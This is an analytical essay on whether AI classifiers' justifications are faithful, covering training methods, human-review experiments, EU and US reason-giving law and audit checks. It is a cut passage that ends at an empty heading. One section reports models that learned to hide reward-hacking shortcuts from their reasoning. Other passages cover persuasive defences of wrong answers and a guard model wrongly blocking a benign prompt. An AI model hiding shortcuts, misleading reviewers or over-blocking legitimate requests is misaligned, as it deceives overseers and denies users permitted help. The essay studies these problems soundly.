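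This makes complete independence unlikely, but the 2020 paper describes its tests as necessary, not sufficient. A shared representation of the stuck-process prompt can record both that it is in lower case and that it contains "kill". Even if the label depends mostly on the lower case and the explanation mostly on "kill", scrambling the prompt would make both worse. LEG's gain may also have a simpler cause, since a safe label implies that none of the prompt's words should be marked as unsafe.

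More accurate labels also don't prove that a classifier has learned to justify them. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found that adding explanations to the worked examples in a prompt often made the model's labels more accurate. Some of the benefit remained when they swapped in explanations from other examples. The study tested prompting, not training, but it shows that explanations can improve labels for reasons other than their content.

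A stricter filter wouldn't help the user who typed in lower case. "The user asks how to kill (clause 4)" could be a good explanation for most of the prompts the student learned from. To teach the student to mention lower case, someone would first have to change the capitals in some prompts, run the student on them to discover that case matters, and then write explanations that report the result.

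## Can training make justifications more faithful?

Whether a justification is faithful depends on the model that assigned the label. Suppose two guard models both block "how do i kill a stuck process on my server", the first because of the word "kill" and the second because of the missing capitals. A justification that cites "kill" is faithful for only the first model.

To train a model to give faithful justifications, a developer has to get the training targets from that model, either by changing its inputs and recording the effect on its labels, or by measuring its internal activity. These measurements apply only to that model, and because training changes it, they can go out of date before training ends.

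### Naming the most influential word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, chose their targets with a simple attribution method. They replaced each word of an input in turn with "[REDACTED]" and measured how much the model's probability for its own label fell. The word whose replacement caused the largest fall became the target. In the stuck-process prompt, that word would be "kill".

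The researchers trained two open chat models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, to judge whether a tweet is positive or negative, decide how two sentences relate, and sort news items by topic. For each task, the models had to explain their answers in three styles. For "I hate waking up early", the model should name the word ("hate"), redact it ("I [REDACTED] waking up early"), or replace it so that the label changes ("I love waking up early"). To test an explanation, the researchers made the edit it implied and gave the edited text to the model in a fresh session. This table gives the share of explanations whose edit changed the label, before and after training.

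| | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, naming | 12.0% → 30.0% | 19.9% → 45.7% | 24.8% → 19.9% |
| 7B, redacting | 10.2% → 27.1% | 24.4% → 35.5% | 23.7% → 32.3% |
| 7B, replacing | 17.3% → 24.1% | 7.6% → 17.0% | 8.7% → 24.9% |
| 13B, naming | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| 13B, redacting | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| 13B, replacing | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

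Fifteen of the 18 scores rose. Training the same models on correct labels without explanations mostly left the scores unchanged or lowered them.

The scores look low partly because removing any one word leaves most labels unchanged. On tweets, redacting the target word changed the 7B model's label only 34.2% of the time. With only two possible labels, hardly any other choice of word could have changed the label more often, so the trained model's 30.0% is close to the highest score one could expect.

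Some of the improvement carried over to situations outside the models' training. When the prompt allowed any number of words, the 7B model's score for naming words in tweets rose from 21.6% to 45.1%. Longer lists are more likely to change a label, but the improvement held when Doi and colleagues compared lists of equal length. It did not hold consistently for redacting or replacing words. The 13B model trained to name words in tweets also gained 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news, and it got better at redacting and replacing words in tweets. These gains are decent evidence that it learned more than an answer format.

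However, if training makes a model's labels easier to change, every explanation scores better on this test, including a bad one. Training did affect the labels. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but after training on naming, accuracy on news fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the 7B model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the 13B model. Accuracy on tweets rose for both models, so the improvement in explanation scores there is easier to believe. Redacting a random word before and after training would have shown how much of the improvement came from less stable labels.

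The targets also inherit the limits of the attribution method, which could not reveal a reaction to missing capitals.

### Rewarding a mention only when the factor mattered

Cheah and colleagues didn't write any target explanations. They let the model explain itself in its own words and rewarded it according to what an experiment had found. The experiment inserts a factor into a question. The factor is either a random adverb or adjective, or an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which always favours a wrong answer. Training then works like this:

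1. The model answers the question with and without the factor. If the answers differ, the influence I is 1, otherwise 0.
2. In a new context, the model receives the changed question and its own answer, and writes an explanation. If the explanation mentions the factor, M is 1, otherwise 0.
3. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise.

The model writes 16 explanations for each question, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that earned more than the others more likely in future.

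Random words seldom change an answer, so a model that never mentioned them would be rewarded almost every time. Cheah and colleagues therefore kept sampling factors until the answer had changed in half of the examples. A model that always mentions the factor then receives an average reward of 0.5, as does a model that never mentions it. They had to build a separate dataset for each model, because a word that changes one model's answer may not change another's.

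Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were trained on sentence pairs and questions about social situations, then tested on new examples from the same datasets and on two datasets not used in training. The scores are Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether a factor changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

| Model and factor | Same datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, opinion | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
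| Qwen, opinion | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |
| Llama, random word | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |

A simple reward produced large gains, but on new datasets the gains depend on the factor. Scores for random words stayed close to zero on new datasets, although the paper calls generalization across datasets consistent. Opinions may be easier because they came from about 20 fixed phrasings, which the model could learn to recognise in any dataset.

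Training on one kind of factor did little to improve scores on the other. The paper's text says that Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, and treats this as a hint that the model had learned a general rule linking influence to disclosure. In the results table, however, 0.178 is the score on random words after training on opinions, up from 0.048. The model trained on random words scored 0.057 on opinions, up from 0.038, so the argument for a general rule loses its main support.

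Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given factor had changed their answer. They conclude that the trained models could often identify influential factors but had not learned to disclose them. When explaining an answer, the models still gave generic reasons or denied that the factor had mattered. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will mention a factor unasked just because it answers correctly when asked about it.

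The size of the detection gain is uncertain. For opinions, the text gives scores of 0.664 and 0.607, the same scores it gives for reinforcement learning, but the table gives 0.592 for Qwen, up from −0.049. The table's Llama figures look mixed up, since on random words the model trained on random words scores 0.114 while the one trained on opinions scores 0.667. On new datasets, no detection score in the table exceeds 0.14.

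Reinforcement learning also made explanations shorter, especially when they didn't mention the factor. Shorter explanations are less likely to name something irrelevant, but they can leave out context that a reader needs. The models did not start copying more of the question into their explanations, which would have been another easy way to mention the factor.

A more serious problem is that Cheah and colleagues measured each factor's influence only once, before training. If the word "kill" changes a guard model's label at the start but no longer does halfway through training, explanations that mention "kill" are still rewarded, although they are now false. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's answers or the original ones, and Cheah and colleagues didn't measure how much the answers changed during training. If the scores use the original answers,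 they partly measure how well the trained model describes the original model.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps another model predict

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) repeat the measurements between rounds of training. Their method rewards reasoning traces that help a second model predict what the first would do with a changed input.

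In the main experiments, the question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and the changed input is the same question without the cue. The second model reads the original question, the trace and the answer, then predicts the answer to the changed question. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful. The researchers also have the second model predict without the trace, to test whether its success depended on the trace.

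When a trace fails, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites it to state the cue's influence openly, with up to ten attempts until the second model predicts correctly. Training then makes the good trace more likely and the bad one less likely. Leaving out a small constant, the loss is

−R · log p(good trace and answer) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(bad trace and answer))

The weight R is 5 when the trace changes a prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The researchers run the new model on the questions again after each round, for up to six rounds.

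The score is the square root of the product of two rates, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detects and the share of unaffected answers that it correctly recognises as unaffected. A model scores zero if its traces never report following a cue or always report following one. On sentence pairs, the detection rate for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%, for a score of at least √(0.87 × 0.97), or about 92%. Across four datasets, the score rose by 31 to 48 points. Predictions made without the trace hardly improved, so the gain came from the content of the traces.

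In one question from the ethics data, the user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a husband's last donut and adds "I think the answer is no". Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its trace, called the act minor, and answered no. After training, it argued in its trace that the act was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again answered no. The user can now see that the answer would have been different without the remark, though the training didn't make the model less deferential and wasn't meant to.

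It is unclear whether the new trace describes how the model used to reach such answers. The rewriting step has no information about the model's internal activity, only that the answer changed, and it produces an explanation to fit that change. But the trace comes before the answer, so a model that has learned to write "I will defer to you" may then defer because it has written this. Training could therefore make a trace faithful by changing how the model decides, which is enough for a reader who only wants to know about the current model.

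The training raised Qwen3-235B's score by 35.9 points, while telling the model exactly how the test works raised it by 11.1. Larger models also gained more from training. On cues that were not in the training data, Qwen3-4B rose from about 35% to 61%, and Qwen3-235B rose from about 35% to 70%. Training improved gpt-oss-20b's score by 28 to 47 points on three datasets it had not trained on, including medical exam questions. Training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

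However, the method barely improved the score for cues against an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect, even though the model fitted its training examples perfectly. That score rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favor of an option rose from 34% to 72%.

The gains were also much smaller when a language model generated varied changes to the question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The trace's contribution to the second model's accuracy rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on sentence pairs, and from 1.5 to 3 points on one ethics dataset. On two other datasets, the predictions improved only because the answers became more predictable, and on general-knowledge questions they didn't improve at all. Training on cues didn't help with these varied changes, and training on the varied changes didn't help with cues.

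Part of the reason is that cues are an easy case. Every question had two options, so if a model admits to following the cue, the reader can infer that it would otherwise have given the other answer. When the changes to the question vary, the model has to guess what the reader will want to know. Hase and Potts tested this by putting the cue only in the changed question. The model then had to predict which of six cues might appear, and it often discussed the wrong one. A guard model has the same difficulty when it justifies a decision, because the reader may wonder about "kill", the server, the capitals or anything else in the prompt.

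### Training on internal measurements

The targets can also come from inside the network. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the original model unchanged and train a copy to answer questions about it. Measurements of the original therefore don't become outdated, but strictly speaking, the model isn't explaining itself.

One set of questions trains the copy to predict how swapping internal states affects the model's output. The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of", replace part of its internal state with the state from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the output changes and to what. In another set, the model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and the copy has to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

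The trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts of the hint question right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same data about Qwen, and 8.9% for Qwen without this training. On the swapped states, the figures were 64.0%, 54.1% and 5.0%. Like Mayne and colleagues, Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the trained explainers as evidence of privileged access.

Here too, shared knowledge is a simpler explanation, at least for the hint questions. A copy of Qwen can work out what it would answer without the hint, and that answer will usually match Qwen's because the two started out identical, whereas Llama's will sometimes differ.

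A third set of questions supports the same conclusion. The explainer receives a pattern of internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B and describes the inputs that produce it, such as city names. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 at describing its own patterns, but the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and a version trained for chat scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best. Explainers seem to benefit from having internals similar to the target's rather than from being the same model. Li and colleagues also find that explainers do better the more their internal activity resembles the target's.

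A developer who only wants correct answers doesn't need to settle this. They could freeze a guard model, train a copy on the measured effects of many edits, and ask the copy whether the label would have changed without "kill". To test a single word, it is easier to delete it and rerun the guard model. The copy would be more useful for questions that require access to the network's internals or many runs. Li and colleagues say such answers always need checking against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

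### When training hides the reasons

Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run that acted directly on the text of the model's reasoning and was not part of any production model. The analysis concerns shortcuts, ways to earn the reward without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

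According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were becoming rarer. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a rise in the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The model did not mention about 11 of the original 100, compared with 46 of the 126. The number it discussed openly would then have fallen only from 89 to 80, much less than 61%. Presumably, the model also used fewer or milder words for the shortcuts it still discussed.

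In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

A general-purpose penalty can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an experiment with open models whose training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from the text it would originally have produced. The models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described actually solving the problem. This is probably because the original model was unlikely to write an explicit plan to cheat, so the penalty discouraged writing one.

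### Rewarding disclosure and penalising content

Cheah and colleagues' reward also acts directly on what a model writes about its decisions. But when an unwelcome factor affected a decision, the reward encourages the model to mention it, which a penalty for unwelcome content would discourage. This table compares the reward with a simple penalty of 1 for mentioning an unwelcome factor.

| | Reward for accurate disclosure | Penalty for unwelcome content |
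|---|---|---|
| Factor changed the label, justification mentions it | 1 | −1 |
| Factor changed the label, justification omits it | 0 | 0 |
| Factor had no effect, justification mentions it | 0 | −1 |
| Factor had no effect, justification omits it | 1 | 0 |

Under the penalty, a model always scores better by not mentioning the factor, whether or not the factor affected its decision. Under the reward, omitting the factor lowers the model's score exactly when the omission would mislead the reader. The penalty is easier to apply, however, because it requires only the justification's text, while the reward requires running the model on a changed input.

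A company could easily make a guard model's justifications less faithful by accident. Suppose the model blocks a question about servers and gives the justification "The prompt contains the word 'kill'". Users complain that this is a stupid reason, so the company asks people to rate justifications and penalises the ones they dislike. The model can then keep blocking prompts that contain "kill" but give justifications about attackers instead. Users may complain less, but developers lose the sentence that would have led them to the fault. It would be safer to penalise only the incorrect label, not the justification.

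Even a penalty for ungrounded statements carries some of this risk. If a guard model has actually misread a prompt as a threat against a colleague, penalizing it for mentioning the colleague may teach it to omit that detail from its justification without correcting the misreading.

A reward for disclosure can also fail, because a model can earn it without informing the reader. Cheah and colleagues inserted "smilingly" into a claim about a fashion model, which changed Qwen's answer. Before training, Qwen's explanation mentioned that the claim introduced "the idea of smiling", but it received no reward because the program searched for the inserted word. After training on opinions, the explanation contained "smilingly" and received the reward. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from repeating the exact word.

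In another example, a man called Remy is in a hurry to give directions. When the word "tutorially" was inserted, a trained model answered that he would want to make sure the directions were accurate. Its explanation was that he would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer and doesn't mention any effect of the inserted word, but it earned the full reward because it contained "tutorially".

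Having a second model judge the text avoids this dependence on exact words, because a trace is rewarded for helping with a prediction. But the first model can then increase its reward by changing its decisions. Under Hase and Potts's weighting, a trace gets the highest reward when it corrects a wrong prediction, which mostly happens when the cue changed the answer. They warn that a weight above 5 can make the model follow cues more often. The equivalent in a guard model would be letting more prompts through because the user wrote "I'm sure this is fine" and giving that reason every time, which would make the classifier worse even though its justifications were faithful.

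Cheah and colleagues measured influence only once, which removes this incentive because changing the labels no longer changes the reward. But the measurements then go out of date. A developer who measures repeatedly should also track how often each kind of edit changes the label. If that rate rises during training, the model may be earning its reward by becoming more sensitive to the edits.

A model can also learn which factors the experimenter tends to insert. The weak transfer between random words and opinions suggests that this is a real risk, and a high score on the factors used in training wouldn't reveal it. The developer can check for it by leaving some kinds of change out of training. For example, they could train the guard model on swapped words and added opinions, then test it on prompts that differ only in capitalization. If its justifications mention capitalization when it changes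 the label and omit it when it doesn't, the model has learned more than a list of factors to mention.

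## Do justifications help people review and contest decisions?

Suppose the guard model has blocked the question about the stuck process. The user must decide whether to reword the prompt, appeal or give up, and so needs to know what to change or dispute. If the user appeals, a moderator must decide whether to uphold the label, and so needs to tell whether it is right. A justification can help one of them without helping the other. Most experiments have studied people in the moderator's position, although most laws about giving reasons protect people in the user's position.

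### Faster review

Professional moderators know their rules well, so a justification might save them time even if it can't improve their judgment. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainability and Hate Speech* with 25 experienced Snapchat moderators. Each judged three batches of 800 posts, most of them hateful. In one batch they saw only the post. In another they also saw the text of the rule it supposedly broke. In the third, tags marked the words that named the target and the words that made up the abuse.

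The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average 18 seconds. That is about 22 minutes for every 1,000 posts. Showing the text of the rule saved no time, and only 8% of the moderators said they consistently took it into account, compared with 60% for the tags. On the stuck-process prompt, tags would mark "kill" as the harm and "process" as the target, so a moderator could quickly reject the label. A moderator given only the text of clause 4 would have to find that mismatch themselves.

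Neither kind of explanation measurably changed accuracy, including on the posts that broke no rule and those that came with a deliberately wrong explanation, each a tenth of the total. Experienced moderators can apparently ignore a bad justification. But the tags came from human annotators. The best model then available for producing them had an F1 score of only 53 out of 100, and tags that are wrong so often might not save any time.

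### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

People who aren't trained for a task may be easier to mislead. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told three language models to defend wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. People rated how convincing each answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the defence. GPT-4's defences raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53, while those of Claude and GPT-3.5 raised it by 0.1 or less. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was the most persuasive, because its defences had more room to raise the ratings. The initial ratings should have been similar for all three models, but they ranged from 2.96 to 3.74.

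A reviewer can cope with wrong answers that sound convincing, as long as right answers sound more convincing. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for both right and wrong answers to 100 commonsense questions. They collected 3,000 ratings of the answers' plausibility on a five-point scale and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers without arguments.

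Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by about 0.46 points, while arguments for right answers lowered theirs by 0.26 points on questions about social situations and 0.44 on general commonsense questions. Palta and colleagues suggest that people begin to doubt something obvious when they see somebody arguing for it. The average rating gap between right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.85 points to 1.04, which made the two harder to tell apart.

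In both studies, researchers told the models to write their arguments, so the results show how well a model can defend a wrong answer, but not how often a classifier's own justification has this effect. The same limit applies to *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), in which over 200 participants trusted wrong answers with deliberately persuasive explanations almost as much as right answers with ordinary ones.

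### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to classify short news extracts as left, centre or right, then showed them GPT-4o's own label and explanation and let them change their answers. The participants' overall agreement with the reference labels was 47% both before and after, although individual answers may have changed.

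The justifications raised participants' agreement with the reference label from 68% to 76% when GPT-4o's label matched it and lowered agreement from 26% to 18% when it didn't, so the two effects cancelled out. Participants' confidence rose equally in both cases, by almost half a point on a seven-point scale.

The reference labels reflect each publisher's usual leaning, which may not fit every article. Participants saw the label and the explanation together, so part of the effect must be due to the label. The explanation probably mattered too, because people changed 19.9% of their decisions after a detailed explanation and 7.5% after a brief one.

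A justification's effect on reviewers' overall accuracy also depends on how often the classifier is right. Suppose a justification makes reviewers 8 points more accurate when the label is right and 8 points less accurate when it is wrong. If 95% of the labels in a test are right, overall accuracy rises by 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 8 = 7.2 points. But people mostly appeal labels they think are wrong, so appealed labels are likely to include many more mistakes. If 70% of them are wrong, the same justification lowers accuracy by 3.2 points. A company that tested the justification on ordinary traffic would wrongly expect it to help with appeals.

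A single overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether explanations help people when the model is wrong. *LLM4Trust* (2026), for example, reports that explanations made 20 volunteers 28.97% more accurate at evaluating trust. That is encouraging, but the volunteers might have improved only on the questions the model had answered correctly.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report the two figures separately. They showed five groups of 25 school leavers eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The participants, who mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves, earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how well each group told right answers from wrong ones.

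| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures show that reasoning traces helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones just as well as arguments for and against did, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments helped. The traces made people accept more of the right answers without making them accept more of the wrong ones. The arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about seven points, but each figure comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

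The choice between a trace and a two-sided argument depends on which mistake does more harm. A moderator can keep a harmless user blocked by accepting a wrong "unsafe" label, or let a dangerous prompt through by rejecting a correct one.

Two-sided arguments didn't help the participants in Palta and colleagues' study. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.85 points to about 1.2 when participants saw the arguments. They could already judge these commonsense questions well without help, so two-sided arguments may be useful mainly to people who can't judge the answer for themselves.

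Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided arguments got the highest share of positive responses (83%) and the reasoning traces the lowest (56.5%). Yet a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written those arguments afterwards to support DeepSeek-R1's answers.

### Rewarding explanations that lead to right decisions

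Developers can train a model directly on whether its explanations help people decide correctly. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for judging whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. Their explanations list features to look for, such as "Look for em dashes," without stating an answer.

The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people who had read a text with one of these lists. They used the decisions to train a simulator, which estimates how likely a person is to answer "human" or "AI" after reading a given text and explanation. They then trained an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, to write new explanations, with the reward

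log S(correct answer | text, explanation)

where S is the simulator's estimated probability. If an explanation raises the estimated chance of a correct decision from 50% to 60%, the reward rises from −0.69 to −0.51. Smaller terms discourage long explanations and large departures from the original model's writing. The simulator is far from perfect. Given two explanations of the same text, it identified the more helpful one about 64% of the time. It was still good enough to train on.

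In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions. This table gives their estimated accuracy.

| | All texts | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Five other kinds of explanation | 51.2% to 55.2% | 59.9% to 63.3% | below 50% |
| Trained on human decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

The other explanations mostly made people more likely to answer "human", which helped with human-written texts but not with AI-written ones. One set came from a model trained on 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations, and it left people no better at spotting AI-written texts than having no explanation. Training on what people like therefore gave different results from training on what helps them. Training on what helps people also worked on a second task, guessing a US politician's party from a speech, where accuracy was 61.7% with the trained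 explanations and 50.7% without explanations.

The reward doesn't depend on faithfulness. It uses the correct answer and human responses. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out using these to measure faithfulness, but Shu and colleagues were aiming at better decisions. During training, the model receives the text without the correct answer, so to earn the reward it has to identify who wrote the text and then select features that will lead a reader to the same conclusion.

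The same words can often support either conclusion. One AI-written post contains the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". An explanation can describe this as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a person. After training, 81.4% of the explanations for AI-written texts cited features that suggest an AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

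The list of features may therefore mainly pass on the model's own label. None of the groups saw the label alone, so the experiment can't show whether the features added anything. A bare label might even have helped more, since a language model playing a participant was right 76.4% of the time with the untrained explanations. If the explanations do work by passing on a label, they will mislead people whenever that label is wrong. The table can't show how often this happened, because it separates texts by who wrote them, not by whether the explanation pointed to the correct label.

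### Can people safely act on an unfaithful explanation?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should judge explanations by actionability as well as plausibility and faithfulness. They propose experiments that compare people's accuracy, confidence, speed and workload with and without an explanation. They also suggest that a medical model could present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. But they say an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". If they are right, nobody should use Shu and colleagues' explanations before testing their faithfulness, however much the explanations improve decisions.

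This claim is too strong when a moderator can check the stated reason against the rule, as the stuck-process case showed. Similarly, a judge can accept a good argument from a lawyer who was paid to make it.

A faithful explanation can still lead a reader to the wrong decision. A reasoning trace might accurately report a calculation that contains a mistake, and a reader who can't do the calculation could accept the wrong answer. A faithful explanation can also give a bad reason for a correct label. If the guard model blocks "How do I kill my neighbour without getting caught?" only because the prompt contains "kill", a moderator who rejects the label along with the reason will let a dangerous prompt through.

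Herrewijnen and colleagues are right about actions that depend on what the classifier will do next. Suppose the user with the stuck process reads in the justification that an answer could help an attacker. The user adds "This is my own server" and tries again, but the prompt still contains the word "kill", so the guard model blocks it again.

Most people affected by a decision are in the user's position for at least some of their choices. Someone whose loan application a classifier has refused might correct a wrong income figure, pay off a debt before applying again, or appeal. To correct the figure, she has to know what data the lender used. Paying off the debt makes sense only if it counted against her, so for that choice the lender's reason has to be faithful. To appeal, she needs a specific reason that she can dispute and that the lender has to defend.

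### Legal duties to give reasons

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. When she sought an explanation, she received information, including a score, that was easy to understand. But it couldn't have been the reason for the refusal, because it showed that her credit standing was very good.

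The court held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so an explanation that is merely plausible is not enough. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, which rules out simply handing over a formula or describing every step of the process.

A language model's untested self-explanation would hardly meet that standard. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions the more practical option of telling the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by changing the data and rerunning the classifier.

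The customer would have struggled to check any explanation herself. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she would need a list of scores produced by the same calculation in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could expose other people's data or trade secrets. If a company raises that objection, the Court of Justice requires it to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

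The right covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A refused loan can qualify, but a blocked question about a server is very unlikely to.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies to decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, for example in lending or hiring. A person who considers that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, as under the GDPR, but it doesn't have to be fully automated.

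The wording doesn't clearly require an explanation of what caused the system's label. A bank might say that a low automated score was the main ground for a refusal and that an employee confirmed it, without saying what lowered the score. That would accurately describe the bank's procedure but wouldn't tell the applicant what to change. A court could still read "meaningful" as strictly here as the Court of Justice did in the GDPR case.

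It is also not entirely clear whether people can use this right yet. The EU AI Act originally had the right start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation took effect six days before that date, and according to the law firm Cooley, it extends deadlines for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the general start date still stands and only certain obligations and systems have more time.

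The right to an explanation in Article 86 probably applies already, because the article is outside Chapter III, which contains the main duties for high-risk systems. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the proposal to delay that chapter until December 2027 at the latest for systems like those used in lending and hiring. However, Chapter III also contains the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right to an explanation is delayed too.

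For content moderation, the main EU provision is Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied since February 2024. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account for breaking the law or the platform's terms, it must tell the user which facts it relied on, which rule it applied and why the content breaks that rule. It must also say whether it used automated means and how the user can challenge the decision. This explanation has to be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively.

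The platform's duty is mainly to give an intelligible reason. Suppose a classifier removes a post because it is written in lower case, and the platform's notice cites the rule against threats. The user can dispute that reason by pointing out that the post threatens nobody. But the platform must state what it relied on, and if no person looked at the post, the decision did not rely on that rule. If a moderator had checked the post against the rule before removing it, the notice would be true, though it would still contain no information about the classifier.

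US credit law prioritizes accurate reasons over ones that make sense to the applicant. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. According to the rule's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must name such a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

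However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" in a notice without adding that the residence was too short. An applicant who reads "age of automobile" may know the true cause of the refusal but not whether a newer car would help. The lender could answer that question with a tested counterfactual of the kind the Court of Justice suggests, such as "with a car less than five years old, you would have qualified."

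## How can an auditor check justifications in use?

An applicant who is given the reason "age of automobile" can dispute it, but she can't find out whether the lender's reasons are generally true. An auditor with access to the classifier and its records can, but doesn't have time to test every justification thoroughly when the system makes thousands of decisions a day. A practical audit therefore uses quick checks on every justification and slower ones only on a sample and on cases that look suspicious.

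### Three checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The cheapest check is groundedness, or whether the input contains what the justification mentions. A program can run it on every decision.

Next, the auditor can check whether the cited evidence supports the label by giving the classifier only the cited words. The justification about an attacker relies on the process and the server. If the guard model labels "a process on my server" safe, those words don't account for the label "unsafe". The model labels the word "kill" unsafe by itself, so a justification that cites it passes this check. But passing shows only that the model is consistent, so someone still has to compare the cited words with the rule.

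Checking whether the cited evidence caused the label takes the most work. The auditor has to edit that evidence, for example by changing "kill" to "stop", and rerun the model. One edit is often not enough, because the input may contain a second cause of the label.

Evidence can support a label without having caused it. For example, the guard model described earlier, which blocks prompts without capital letters, labels "how do i kill a stuck process on my server" unsafe and cites the word "kill" from the prompt. It also labels "kill" unsafe when that is the whole prompt, because the word is in lower case. But when the auditor changes "kill" to "stop" in the original prompt, the label stays "unsafe", and when the auditor adds the missing capitals, it becomes "safe".

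| Justification for "unsafe" | Does the input contain it? | Do the cited words get the same label alone? | Does changing them change the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The user threatens to kill a colleague." | No | Nothing to test | Nothing to test |
| "An answer could help an attacker take the server offline." | Mostly | No | No |
| "The prompt contains the word 'kill'." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The user asks how to kill", from the model that reacts to lower case | Yes | Yes | No |

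### Screening for tampered classifiers

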